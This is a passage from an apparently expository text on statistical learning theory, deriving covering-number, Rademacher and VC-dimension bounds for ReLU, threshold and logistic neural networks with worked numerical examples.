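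ReLU networks also have the scaling symmetry noted earlier, between the parameters into a hidden unit and its outgoing weights, which lets us remove one parameter per hidden unit. Starting with the first layer, we scale up the parameters into each unit until the largest reaches B in absolute value. The outgoing weights shrink, so they remain within their limit. One parameter into each unit is now B or −B and no longer needs a grid. We only record which parameter it is and its sign, and the number of possibilities does not depend on ε.

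*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, by Deng, Shen and Xiong, combines the two symmetries. With H hidden units, and G for the product n₁! · n₂! · …, the bound is

N(ε) ≤ (M′/G) · ε^(−(W−H)).

M′ again depends on the architecture and the weight limit but not on ε. For every fixed architecture with at least two units in each hidden layer, the paper proves a lower bound of order ε^(−(W−H)), so the exponent W − H is exact. For networks with one hidden layer, dividing by G is also correct, up to a constant, as ε shrinks to 0. For deeper networks, the proof requires that almost every function in the class determine its weights up to reordering and scaling. Which deep architectures have this property is an open question.

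The same paper proves that a sufficiently smooth map of the whole parameter space leaves every function unchanged only if it is a combination of reordering and scaling, so there are no other symmetries of this kind to exploit.

Removing H from the exponent helps most when each unit has few inputs. A network with one input and a hidden layer of 128 units has 385 parameters, and scaling removes 128 of them, about a third. In a deep network of constant width k, each unit has k + 1 incoming parameters, and scaling removes only one of these per unit. A ReLU network with the shape of the five-layer example would lose 400 of its 31,501 parameters, or 1.3%.

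The reduction from reordering holds for any activation, including sigmoids, but the reduction from scaling does not apply to sigmoid networks because it requires σ(λt) = λσ(t) for every λ > 0. Doubling a logistic unit's incoming weights and bias halves the width of its transition from 0 to 1. Halving the outgoing weights then halves the height of the step but does not restore its width.

Logistic units have one symmetry that ReLU units lack. Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), we can reverse the signs of all parameters into and out of a unit and correct the biases in the next layer without changing the network's function. At best, this halves the size of the cover for each hidden unit, which reduces the logarithm of the covering number by 400 ln 2, or about 277, in the example. Like reordering, it divides the covering number by a constant and leaves the exponent of 1/ε unchanged.

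*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* also treats activations with several bends, such as max(−1, min(t, 1)), a piecewise linear version of a sigmoid. Scaling fails for this function because it changes the distance between the two bends. The upper bound for such activations has exponent W, while the general lower bound has exponent (W − H)/7. The exponent is again W − H if the values entering each layer's units stay near a single bend, where the activation behaves like a shifted ReLU or Leaky ReLU, a variant with two different slopes.

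For logistic units, the exponent W in the grid bound cannot be lowered. Shen cites work from the 1990s which proves that the function computed by a tanh network determines its weights up to reordering and sign flips, except in degenerate cases, such as when a unit has no effect on the output. The same is true of logistic networks, because the logistic function is a shifted and rescaled tanh. Only finitely many parameter settings then give the same function, and near a typical setting, every direction in the W-dimensional parameter space changes the function. For a fixed architecture, the covering number therefore grows at least like ε^(−W) as ε shrinks to 0.

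## Covering bounds that depend on weight norms instead of the number of parameters

For the covers in the previous section, ln N is the number of parameters W times a logarithm, so adding units raises the bound even when their weights are tiny. Bartlett's bound from the first section (1996; journal version 1998) avoids this by limiting the sum of the absolute values of the weights into each unit. Applying a random sampling argument once per layer keeps W out of the bound but also produces its large exponent, L(L+1)/2.

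### Sampling connections at random

Suppose a unit receives the input u = a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, where the functions hᵢ have values in [−1, 1] and |a₁| + … + |aₙ| ≤ V. We draw T terms independently at random. Each draw picks term i with probability |aᵢ|/V and picks nothing with the remaining probability. A draw counts as V·hᵢ if aᵢ is positive, −V·hᵢ if aᵢ is negative, and 0 if nothing is picked. At any x, the expected value of a draw is u(x), and the mean of the T draws has variance at most V²/T.

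Averaged over the sample points, the expected squared error is therefore at most V²/T. At least one outcome of the draws must do as well as the expectation, so some combination of T terms lies within V/√T of u in the root-mean-square gap. Each draw has 2n + 1 possible results. Taking T = V²/ε² and ignoring rounding, we get

ln N(ε) ≤ (V²/ε²) · ln(2n + 1)

for fixed functions hᵢ. With V = 5 and ε = 0.1, 2,500 draws are enough. For a unit with a million inputs, ln N is then at most about 36,300, while any bound that charges for each weight would be in the millions. The argument is due to Maurey, and Pisier published it in 1980.

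In a deep network the functions hᵢ are themselves outputs of adjustable units, and there are infinitely many of them. We first replace each hᵢ by a stand-in from a cover of the layer below, and then sample among the stand-ins. Let the activation have values in [−1, 1] and Lipschitz constant C, and let N_l(ε) be the covering number of the functions that one unit in layer l can compute. If we give half of the allowed error to the stand-ins and half to the sampling, we get

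ln N_l(ε) ≤ (2CV/ε)² · ln( 3N_(l−1)(ε/(2CV)) ).

The number of units in the layer no longer appears, because all of them share one cover. But each step down multiplies the bound by a new factor of 1/ε² and also requires a finer scale. After L layers, up to a constant factor,

ln N(ε) ≤ (2CV)^(L(L+1)) · ln(2d + 1) / ε^(2L).

For a fixed ε, the square root of ln N/m has the form of Bartlett's error term, with the exponent L(L+1)/2.

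The exponent is 2L because the cover describes a tree. The output unit keeps about 1/ε² connections, each leading to a unit that keeps about 1/ε² of its own, and so on down to the inputs. In the five-layer example of the previous section, where CV = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 3 × 10^50, compared with 551,000 from rounding the parameters to a grid, so the bound without W is useful in this example only for impossibly large networks.

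### Covering a whole layer at once

*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) avoids the tree by sampling a whole layer's connections together. The network has weight matrices A₁, …, A_L and no biases. We assume every activation has Lipschitz constant 1 and maps 0 to 0, as ReLU and tanh do. The logistic sigmoid doesn't qualify because it maps 0 to 1/2.

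Assume that the spectral norm of Aᵢ, the largest factor by which it stretches the Euclidean length of a vector, is at most sᵢ, and that the Euclidean lengths of the weight vectors into the units of layer i sum to at most bᵢ. Let k be the largest width, including the input, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the m inputs. We now measure Euclidean distance over the whole sample, so a root-mean-square gap of ε corresponds to a distance of ε√m.

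**One layer.** Let Y be the matrix of outputs from the layer below on the m sample points, with one row per unit. The product AᵢY is a sum with one term for each connection: the weight times the row of the unit it comes from. We rescale every row to length 1 and move its length into the coefficient. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute coefficients for one receiving unit sum to at most the length of its weight vector times ‖Y‖, so those for the whole layer sum to at most bᵢ‖Y‖. Maurey's argument then gives a cover of the possible products AᵢY at distance εᵢ with

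ln N ≤ (bᵢ²‖Y‖²/εᵢ²) · ln(2k²).

The width enters only through the logarithm, as the number of connections to choose from.

The layers before layer i stretch the data by at most s₁⋯s_(i−1), so the input Y to layer i satisfies ‖Y‖ ≤ ‖X‖ · s₁⋯s_(i−1). The layers after it multiply the error εᵢ by at most s_(i+1)⋯s_L. To keep the total error within ε, we choose the εᵢ so that the terms εᵢ · s_(i+1)⋯s_L sum to at most ε over all layers.

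**Choosing the scales.** Let αᵢ be the fraction of the total error that we allow layer i to cause, so that εᵢ = αᵢε/(s_(i+1)⋯s_L) and the fractions sum to 1. Let P = s₁⋯s_L. The norms before and after layer i combine, and the total cost is

ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖²P²/ε²) · ln(2k²) · Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ².

It remains to minimise the sum. With a Lagrange multiplier for the condition Σαᵢ = 1, the derivative 2(bᵢ/sᵢ)²/αᵢ³ must be the same for every layer, so αᵢ is proportional to (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3). Substituting this back gives

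ln N(ε) ≤ (‖X‖²P²/ε²) · ln(2k²) · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )³.

The product P is squared because the number of draws grows with the square of the ratio between the size of the data and the allowed error. The power 2/3 comes from dividing the error optimally.

The sampled matrices need not satisfy the limits sᵢ and bᵢ, although the estimate of ‖Y‖ relies on these limits. We can replace each matrix with one that satisfies them and gives nearly the same product, but this doubles the radius and multiplies the bound by 4. The published proof omits this factor, but the factor does not affect the order of growth.

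For example, suppose a network has eight inputs, eight hidden units with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, and one output unit with a weight vector of length 1. Then s₁ = s₂ = 1, b₁ = 8 and b₂ = 1. The powers are 8^(2/3) = 4 and 1^(2/3) = 1, so the hidden layer gets 4/5 of the error and the output layer gets 1/5. The last factor in the bound is then 5³ = 125, whereas dividing the error equally would make it 4 × (64 + 1) = 260. For inputs of length 1 and a root-mean-square gap of 0.1, ln N is at most about 60,700, before the factor of 4.

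Rounding the 72 weights to a grid gives a bound of only about 340. But if the hidden layer has a million units and the same limits apply, the norm bound rises only to about 354,000, while the network has nine million weights.

The main question is whether the limits can stay the same as layers get wider. In a layer with k units, the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 and k, and it equals k when the weight vectors are orthogonal and of equal length. If every layer is like this, the bound grows like k², as does the number of parameters. Bartlett's 1996 condition is weaker because it limits each unit separately and allows any number of units.

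Bartlett and colleagues also allow a fixed reference matrix for each layer and measure bᵢ from that matrix. For a residual network, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix is a sensible reference.

We could turn the cover into a generalisation bound by applying a union bound at a single scale. If ln N = K/ε², with distance measured by the root-mean-square gap, this gives an error of order (K/m)^(1/4). Dudley's entropy integral improves this to order √(K/m), up to a factor of ln m. It links each function to a chain of successively closer approximations and applies the union bound to the small steps between them.

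For a classifier with several outputs, the margin is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the largest other output. If every input has length at most B, the probability of misclassifying a new example exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ by a term of order

(BP/(γ√m)) · ( Σᵢ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

up to logarithms and a term for the confidence level. The number of classes does not appear explicitly.

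### Removing layers from a Rademacher average

Rademacher complexity gives another way to bound the generalisation gap, without a cover. For a class of functions, it is the expected value of the largest sum (1/m)·Σ ξᵢf(xᵢ) over all f in the class, where the ξᵢ are independent random signs. It measures how well the class can fit noise, and the gap is at most twice the complexity plus a term for the confidence level. For linear functions w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ M and inputs of length at most B, the complexity is at most MB/√m in any dimension.

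Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, reduce a deep ReLU network to this linear case one layer at a time. Let the Frobenius norm of Aᵢ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, be at most Fᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality takes the last matrix out of the average at the price of a factor F_L. A standard contraction inequality then removes the activation, at the price of a factor 2. Repeating this down to the inputs gives a bound of order

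2^(L−1) · F₁⋯F_L · B/√m.

The width disappears because the largest value over all matrices with a given Frobenius norm occurs when a single unit has all the weight.

Limiting only the Euclidean length of the weight vector into each unit does not control complexity independently of width. Suppose the limit is 1. If we make H copies of a ReLU unit and average them with weights 1/H, the average equals the original unit's output, but the averaging unit's weight vector has length 1/√H. We can therefore multiply its weights by √H without exceeding the limit. This scales the output by √H, which grows without bound as we add copies. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that among limits on each unit separately, only a limit on the sum of absolute weights, as in Bartlett's bound, controls complexity independently of width.

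The factor 2^(L−1) is not necessary. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, remove the layers inside an exponential. If Z is the largest value of Σ ξᵢf(xᵢ), Jensen's inequality gives, for any λ > 0,

E Z ≤ (1/λ) · ln E exp(λZ).

Each removal still costs a factor of 2, but these factors now stand inside the logarithm, where they contribute L ln 2. After the last removal, only the length of Σ ξᵢxᵢ remains, multiplied by F = F₁⋯F_L. Its mean is at most ‖X‖, and it varies little around that mean, so

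E Z ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + λF²‖X‖²/2 + F‖X‖.

With the best choice of λ, the Rademacher complexity is at most

( √(2L ln 2) + 1 ) · F · B/√m.

For ten layers, the factor in front is 4.7, where a factor of 2 per removal gives 512.

This proof needs an activation that satisfies σ(λt) = λσ(t) for λ > 0, such as the ReLU. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) gives a bound for any Lipschitz activation applied to each unit separately. The bound depends on the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others, but not on the width. However, learning with a sample size that doesn't depend on width can take exponentially many samples. For linear predictors with vector outputs and Frobenius norm at most M, the paper proves that the required sample size is about 2^(M²/ε²), up to logarithms in the exponent, and that this cannot be improved.

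Golowich and colleagues point out that the spectral covering bound also grows with depth even when the product of norms is fixed. Since bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1 for every matrix, the sum over layers contributes a factor of at least L^(3/2). With a million examples and P and B equal to 1, the bound is useless for networks of about 100 layers or more.

| Proof | What the weight limits apply to | Depth factor in the error bound, besides the product of norms |
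|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Sum of absolute weights into each unit | (1/ε)^L, with V to the power L(L+1)/2 instead of L |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Spectral norms and summed lengths of weight vectors | At least L^(3/2) |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Frobenius norms | 2^(L−1) |
| Golowich and colleagues | Frobenius norms | √L |

The bound with the smaller depth factor is not always the better one, because the two bounds use different norms. For example, suppose a network has five layers, the first four with 100 units and orthogonal weight matrices, and the last with a single output unit whose weight vector has length 1. All spectral norms are 1, but the Frobenius norm of each hidden layer is 10. Up to logarithms and constants, the spectral bound has the factor (4 × 100^(2/3) + 1)^(3/2), or about 814, and the Frobenius bound has a factor of about 36,000. If instead each layer has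 only one unit with nonzero weights, and that unit's weight vector has length 1, the spectral factor is about 11 and the Frobenius factor is about 3.6.

Depth should not always matter. For example, a chain of ReLU units with one unit per layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU unit, however long the chain is. Golowich and colleagues extend this to wider networks. If the product of the Frobenius norms is at most F and the product of the spectral norms is at least G, then the product of the layers' ratios of Frobenius to spectral norm is at most F/G. In a deep network, one of the early layers must therefore have a ratio close to 1, so its matrix is close to rank one. Everything after that layer depends almost entirely on a single number, so the network is close to a shallow network followed by a function of one variable. This gives a bound of order BF · √(ln(F/G)/√m), up to logarithms,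 which does not contain L but decreases only like m^(−1/4).

The product of norms is harder to remove. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity of ReLU networks is at least a constant times ‖X‖/m times the product of the spectral norms. Golowich and colleagues add a factor of √k to the lower bound for networks of width k when only the spectral norms are bounded. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, object that the examples behind such lower bounds mainly reflect the scale of the output. A network with one unit per layer can have a very large output without being complex, and a bounded loss would make most of that scale irrelevant.

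### Small covers without a limit on width

For networks with a limit on the absolute weights into each unit, repeated sampling gave ln N of order (1/ε)^(2L). Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, show that the exponent 2 is enough at any depth. They define the classes of functions recursively. The class 𝓑₁ contains affine functions with bounded coefficients. The class 𝓑_L contains all sums

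v₁σ_(s₁)(f₁) + v₂σ_(s₂)(f₂) + …, with |v₁| + |v₂| + … ≤ 1,

and their limits, where each fᵢ belongs to 𝓑_(L−1) and σ_s(t) = σ(st)/s for any s > 0. Dividing by s keeps the slope of the activation fixed, so a steep sigmoid is available but counts as a large weight. The number of terms can be infinite.

For the ReLU, dividing by s changes nothing, and the method of Golowich and colleagues bounds the Rademacher complexity by order √((L + ln d)/m). For tanh and many other activations, Nakhleh and Nowak also have to cover the possible values of s, which adds a logarithm for each layer. They then convert the result into a bound on covering numbers. For activations with Lipschitz constant at most 1, it is of order

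ln N(ε, 𝓑_L) ≤ (L + ln d)/ε² for the ReLU,

and for tanh the factor L + ln d grows by a term of order L ln(L/ε). Distance is the average or root-mean-square gap under any probability distribution on a bounded input region. Such a conversion does not work for every class. Steep, narrow bumps can have a small Rademacher complexity and arbitrarily large covering numbers.

If we ignore biases, a network lies in 𝓑_L scaled up by V^L when the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most V. Scaling a class by c multiplies this bound by c², so ln N is of order V^(2L)/ε², up to factors in L and logarithmic factors. With five layers of tanh units, V = 5 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10^11, apart from those factors and an unspecified constant. Repeated sampling gives about 10^50 for the same norms, most of which is an artifact of the proof.

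For ReLU networks, Nakhleh and Nowak also derive a lower bound of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)) at every depth. The exponent is 1.54 for 10 inputs and 1.94 for 100, so the upper bound is nearly tight when d is large. For networks with one input, they prove that each deep ReLU class fits inside the shallow class 𝓑₂ scaled up by a constant that does not depend on depth. In that case, depth adds complexity only by multiplying weights across layers, not by applying the nonlinearity repeatedly.

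### Replacing the network by Taylor polynomials

A logistic network is smooth, and this gives a cover of another kind. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning*, extend a result that Kohler published earlier in 2026. They study networks that start with a huge number of units and keep only r randomly chosen connections into each unit after the first hidden layer. The weights in the first layer are at most R in absolute value, those between hidden layers are at most B, and the absolute output weights sum to at most Γ. The inputs lie in [−a, a]^d. The proof has four steps:

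1. The logistic function satisfies σ′ = σ − σ², so each of its derivatives is a polynomial in σ. By induction, the derivative of order s is at most 2^(s−1)·(s + 1)! in absolute value.
2. The chain rule carries this through the layers. All partial derivatives of order q of the whole network are at most D = (r + q)^(3q(L−1)) · 2^((q−1)(L−1)) · Γ · B^((L−2)q) · R^q. The width does not appear, because each unit has only r incoming connections and the output weights have a limited sum.
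3. On a cube of side h, a Taylor polynomial of degree q − 1 differs from the network by at most D(dh)^q/q!. We cut the input region into cubes small enough to make this ε/2.
4. The functions that are polynomials of degree q − 1 on each cube form a vector space. Its dimension is at most q^d times the number of cubes, so the vector-space lemma and the pseudo-dimension bound for covers apply.

The vector-space argument, which failed for a second hidden layer, works here because the smooth network is close to functions that form a finite-dimensional space. With outputs clipped to [−β, β], the result is

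ln N(ε) ≤ [ 2(4ed)^d · (2(r + q)³)^(d(L−1)) · (aR)^d · B^(d(L−2)) · (Γ/ε)^(d/q) + 2 ] · ln(12eβ/ε) + ln 3

for every whole number q ≥ 1, where a, β, R, B and Γ are at least 1 and ε is at most 1.

Apart from the last logarithm, the bound grows only like ε^(−d/q), and we can choose q as large as we like. If q grows like ln m, the factor (Γ/ε)^(d/q) stays bounded when Γ and 1/ε are powers of m, and the factor with r + q contributes only a power of ln m. The number of cubes then depends mainly on R^d, where R is the limit on the first-layer weights. Kohler and colleagues need a bound of this kind because their theorem requires the width to grow faster than m^26 even in the simplest case, which would make a bound proportional to W useless.

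The bound is numerically very large. For one input, two hidden layers, r = 8, R = 10, ε = 0.1 and all other limits equal to 1, the best choice of q is 2, which bounds ln N by about 1.6 × 10^10. Yet these networks have slope at most 5, and an elementary cover of all functions on [−1, 1] with slope at most 5 and values in [−1, 1] has ln N of about 113. The bound also depends on the number of connections per unit, so for a fully connected network it again depends on the width, raised to the power 3d(L−1).

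### Between counting weights and measuring them

Many trained networks have a few large weights and many that are close to zero. Counting parameters charges the same for all of them, while a norm bound multiplies the spectral norms of all layers. Nong and Ledent split each weight matrix into two parts. They cover the large entries by counting them and the small ones by a norm argument. To measure sparsity, they use

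‖A‖_p = ( Σ |aᵢⱼ|^p )^(1/p), with 0 < p ≤ 1.

At most (‖A‖_p/t)^p entries of A can exceed a threshold t in absolute value. For example, if a matrix has 100 entries of size 1 and 9,900 of size 0.0001, then for p = 1/2 the sum of |aᵢⱼ|^p is 199, so the matrix counts roughly as 199 weights instead of 10,000.

With the same p for every layer, inputs of length at most B and margin γ, their bound on the generalisation gap is of order

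√(L/m) · γ^(−p/(p+2)) · ( Σᵢ [ B·wᵢ·‖Aᵢ‖_p · Πⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ ]^(2p/(3p+2)) )^((3p+2)/(2p+4)),

up to logarithms and a term of order L/√m. Here sⱼ is the spectral norm of Aⱼ, and wᵢ is a factor of at most k^(3/2) for a network of width k. Multiplying the exponents shows that the spectral norms enter to the power p/(p + 2), which is 1/3 for p = 1 and 1/5 for p = 1/2. In the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, the power is 1. If the spectral norms of the other layers multiply to 1,024, they contribute a factor of 4 at p = 1/2.

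As p tends to 0, the norms drop out and the bound becomes

√( (L/m) · (number of nonzero weights) ).

A network with the same shape as the earlier five-layer example has 31,501 parameters. With 100,000 training examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 1.25 if all the parameters are nonzero and 0.28 if only 5% are. The order p can differ between layers, and the bound holds for any orders we choose after training.

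Another version replaces the product of the spectral norms before layer i with the largest output of the preceding layer on the training data. This removes the worst-case estimate for the earlier layers, but the bound still depends on the norms of the later layers. Nong and Ledent report that their bounds are still vacuous for large, deep networks.

The 2025 paper on rank-sparse networks interpolates in a similar way, but its limit depends on the ranks of the matrices instead of the number of nonzero entries. A 100 × 100 diagonal matrix counts as 100 weights in the sparse bound and 10,000 in the rank bound. A rank-one matrix of the same size with no zero entries counts as 10,000 in the sparse bound and 100 in the rank bound.

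## VC dimension of deep networks, layer by layer

The covers in the last two sections require bounded weights, at least after the first layer. With some activation functions, we can drop this requirement and count labelings instead, which bounds the VC dimension for arbitrary real weights. For threshold and ReLU units, the upper bounds are close to the best possible. For logistic units, the best known bound is larger by many orders of magnitude, and nobody knows whether it has to be.

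In this section the output unit takes the sign of its weighted sum, so every network is a classifier. The running example is a network with 784 inputs (a 28 × 28 pixel image), three hidden layers of 250 units each and one output unit. It has 321,250 weights and 751 biases, so W = 322,001, U = 751 and L = 4.

### Threshold units

Threshold units output only 0 or 1, so we can apply the composition rule for finite-valued classes one unit at a time. We number the units so that each receives only the network's inputs and the outputs of lower-numbered units, and write dᵢ for the number of parameters of unit i. For each pattern of outputs that the first i − 1 units can produce on the sample, the m inputs to unit i are fixed, and by Sauer's lemma the unit can label them in at most (em/dᵢ)^(dᵢ) ways.

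The growth functions therefore multiply:

Π(m) ≤ (em/d₁)^(d₁) · … · (em/d_U)^(d_U) ≤ (emU/W)^W for m ≥ W.

The second inequality holds because the dᵢ sum to W and the logarithm is concave. If the network shatters m points, then 2^m is at most the right-hand side. Solving for m, Anthony and Bartlett obtain a VC dimension below

2W log₂(2U/ln 2).

The bound is credited to Cover in 1968 and this proof to Baum and Haussler. For the example network, the bound on the VC dimension is about 7.1 million, or 22 per parameter. The number of layers does not appear in the bound because each parameter contributes once to the exponent, whichever layer it is in.

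The logarithm is necessary for some networks, even though a single threshold unit has VC dimension W. Maass constructed networks with three layers and binary inputs whose VC dimension is at least (W/132)·log₂(U/16), and Sakurai found networks with two layers and real inputs that also reach order W log W. Other architectures do not reach this order. If the first layer has k units and the second has more than 2^k, the network can compute every Boolean function of the first layer's outputs, so further units in the second layer add parameters but no new labelings.

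A lower bound of order W is easier to prove, and the construction works for the example network. We choose 250 corners of the cube {0, 1}^784, any two of which differ in at least three coordinates. Each corner has 784 neighbours that differ from it in one coordinate, and a single hyperplane passes through all of them and cuts off the corner. We assign each hyperplane to one first-layer unit. By tilting the hyperplane slightly, we can put any subset of the 784 neighbours on the corner's side and the rest on the other side. The neighbours of the other 249 corners lie strictly beyond the hyperplane, so the tilt does not affect them. A second-layer unit then gives a point label 0 if it lies on the corner's side of at least one hyperplane, and the remaining layers pass the label on. The network therefore shatters all 250 × 784 = 196,000 neighbours.

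ReLU units can do the same. Each first-layer unit outputs a point's distance from the unit's hyperplane if the point is on the corner's side, and 0 otherwise. A point has label 1 exactly when these outputs sum to 0. Logistic units with large enough weights can approximate threshold units on any finite set of points. The VC dimension of the example network is therefore at least 196,000 with any of the three activations.

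### Dividing the parameter space

A ReLU unit has infinitely many possible outputs, so we cannot count output patterns unit by unit. Bartlett and colleagues, in the paper on piecewise linear networks with Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian, fix the m inputs and treat the network's output as a function of its parameters. Take the small network

f(x) = v·max(0, wx + θ) + c.

For an input x₁, the line wx₁ + θ = 0 divides the (w, θ) plane in two. On one side the output is c, and on the other it is v(wx₁ + θ) + c, a polynomial of degree 2 in the parameters. A second input x₂ adds a second line. Within each region, the output at each input is a fixed polynomial. We can therefore bound the number of labelings by counting the regions and the sign patterns of the polynomials on each region.

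Both counts use Warren's lemma:

*As n variables range over the real numbers, the signs of m ≥ n polynomials of degree at most D take at most 2(2emD/n)^n combinations.*

With one variable, the polynomials have at most mD roots in total, which divide the line into at most mD + 1 intervals. Counting both the intervals and the roots gives at most 2mD + 1 sign combinations. The lemma's bound is 4emD, about five times as large.

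In higher dimensions, each polynomial vanishes on a surface, and the signs can change only when we cross a surface. Anthony and Bartlett count the cells between the surfaces by adding the surfaces one at a time. If the earlier surfaces cut a new surface into k pieces, the new surface adds at most k cells. Repeating the argument inside the new surface shows that the number of cells is at most the total number of connected pieces in all the intersections of the surfaces, counting the whole space as the intersection of no surfaces. For three planes in general position, the pieces are the whole space, three planes, three lines and one point, so the bound is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, which is exactly the number of cells.

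Tiny shifts put the surfaces in general position without losing any sign pattern, and then no more than n of them meet at a point. An intersection of several surfaces is the zero set of the sum of the squared polynomials, which has degree at most 2D. Bézout's theorem on the number of solutions of polynomial equations then limits each intersection to 2(2D)^n pieces. The number of cells is at most

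2(2D)^n · [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)] ≤ 2(2emD/n)^n.

For a deep ReLU network, let kᵢ be the number of units in layer i and Wᵢ the number of parameters in layers 1 to i together. The proof divides the parameter space once per layer:

1. The weighted sums in the first layer are mk₁ affine functions of W₁ parameters, one for each unit and sample point. Their signs determine which units are active on which points. By Warren's lemma there are at most 2(2emk₁/W₁)^(W₁) sign patterns, and each pattern defines a region of the parameter space. On each region, every first-layer output at every sample point is a fixed polynomial.
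2. On such a region, the weighted sums in the second layer are fixed polynomials in W₂ parameters. Their degree is at most 2, because they multiply a second-layer weight by a first-layer output. Their signs divide the region into at most 2(2em·2k₂/W₂)^(W₂) smaller ones.
3. In the same way, the weighted sums in layer i have degree at most i, and the layer multiplies the number of regions by at most 2(2em·ikᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ).
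4. At the output unit, the signs of the m polynomials are the labels themselves, so the last factor counts labelings.

The growth function is at most the product of the factors:

Π(m) ≤ ∏ᵢ 2(2em·ikᵢ/Wᵢ)^(Wᵢ), i = 1, …, L.

With R = k₁ + 2k₂ + … + Lk_L, this makes the VC dimension at most

L + (W₁ + … + W_L) · log₂(4eR·log₂(2eR)),

which is at most of order WL log W. In the example, the Wᵢ are 196,250, 259,000, 321,750 and 322,001, their sum is 1,099,001, and R = 1,504. The logarithm is 17.7, so the VC dimension is at most about 19.4 million. The expression WL log₂ W, without any constant, is about 2.4 × 10⁷.

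The proof covers any activation made of finitely many polynomial pieces. With p breakpoints, each layer has p times as many polynomials, which only adds log p to the logarithm. A higher degree increases the bound more. If the pieces have degree D ≥ 2, the degree of the weighted sums in layer i can grow like iD^(i−1), and the bound becomes of order WL log W + WL² for fixed p and D. Bartlett and colleagues prove a second bound, of order WU, by writing the sign of the output as a Boolean formula in polynomial inequalities. This bound is tighter when the number of units U is small compared with L².

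An earlier theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum bounds the VC dimension by counting operations, without using layers. In Anthony and Bartlett's version, if a program with W real parameters can compute every function in a class using t arithmetic operations and comparisons, then the VC dimension of the class is at most 4W(t + 2). Evaluating the example network takes about 643,000 operations, so this bound is about 8 × 10¹¹. Taking the layers into account lowers it by a factor of more than 40,000. The theorem fails if the program can also round a number down to an integer in one step. The floor function is piecewise constant but has infinitely many pieces, and with it the VC dimension can grow exponentially in t.

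### Why weights near the input count more

A parameter in layer i is counted in Wᵢ, Wᵢ₊₁ and so on up to W_L, so the sum W₁ + … + W_L counts a first-layer parameter L times and an output-layer parameter once. Bartlett and colleagues divide this sum by W and call the result the effective depth. It is close to 1 if most parameters are near the output and close to L if most are near the input.

The example network has an effective depth of 3.4. Its first layer holds 61% of the parameters but accounts for 71% of the sum. A second network has 10 inputs, hidden layers of 250, 250 and 784 units, and one output. It also has four layers, but most of its 263,069 parameters lead into the last hidden layer, so its effective depth is only 2.3.

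The bound for ReLU networks depends on depth because a ReLU unit outputs a polynomial in its parameters. Even within a region of parameter space where the first layer's activation pattern is fixed, that layer's weights still affect every later weighted sum and can move any later unit across its breakpoint. A threshold unit outputs a constant within such a region, so the parameters of earlier layers have no further effect and depth drops out of the bound for threshold networks.

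An upper bound alone cannot show that early weights are more powerful, but the networks in the best lower bounds also have most of their parameters in the first layer.

### Storing labels in binary digits

These lower bounds use the same idea as the sine example, where a single frequency stored all the labels in its binary digits. For positive integers n and b, the points to shatter are the nb pairs (i, j) with i from 1 to n and j from 1 to b. The network receives i as a vector of n coordinates with a 1 in position i and 0s elsewhere, and j as a vector of b coordinates encoded the same way.

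Given any labels, we write those of (i, 1), …, (i, b) as the binary digits of a number aᵢ between 0 and 1. A first-layer unit with weights a₁, …, aₙ outputs aᵢ when it receives i. The next layers extract the digits one by one. The first digit is 1 if the number is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the number and subtracting this digit moves the second digit to the front, and the same steps then extract the rest. For example, the labels 1, 0, 1 give the number 0.625. This is at least 1/2, so the first digit is 1, and doubling and subtracting 1 leaves 0.25. This is less than 1/2, so the second digit is 0, and doubling gives 0.5, so the third digit is 1. The last layers select digit j, which is the label of (i, j).

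ReLU units cannot compute a threshold exactly, but numbers with b digits have gaps between them, so a steep ramp that rises within a gap matches the threshold on all of these numbers. Extracting one digit takes a constant number of layers and few parameters. We can therefore take b proportional to L and n proportional to W, and the network shatters a set whose size is of order WL.

Bartlett and colleagues gain a logarithm by reading r digits at once. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and use a few ReLU units per part to detect which one contains the number. A block of this kind has five layers and about (11 + r)·2^r parameters. With r = ½ log₂(W/L), all the blocks together still use only a small share of the parameters, and the network can read of order L log(W/L) digits. This gives a VC dimension of at least

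c·WL log(W/L)

for some constant c > 0. For any L up to W^0.99, it is of the same order as the upper bound WL log W. Both statements concern the best architecture with a given W and L, and a particular architecture may have a much smaller VC dimension.

Digit extraction cannot do better than this. To read the last digit of a b-digit binary number, a network must in effect compute whether an integer below 2^b is odd, and the answer changes 2^b − 1 times as the integer increases from 0 to 2^b − 1. A piecewise linear network with one input has a limited number of linear pieces, so its output can change that many times only if b is at most of order L log(W/L).

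### Logistic units have no pieces

The logistic function is a smooth curve that is not a polynomial on any interval, so we cannot divide the parameter space into regions on which the network's output is a polynomial. Approximating the curve with many short polynomial pieces does not give a bound for the original network either, because a tiny change to an activation can turn a finite VC dimension into an infinite one.

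In one case a change of variables helps. Suppose a network has one hidden layer and its inputs are integers. For a unit with N inputs,

e^(−(w·x + θ)) = e^(−θ) · (e^(−w₁))^(x₁) · … · (e^(−w_N))^(x_N).

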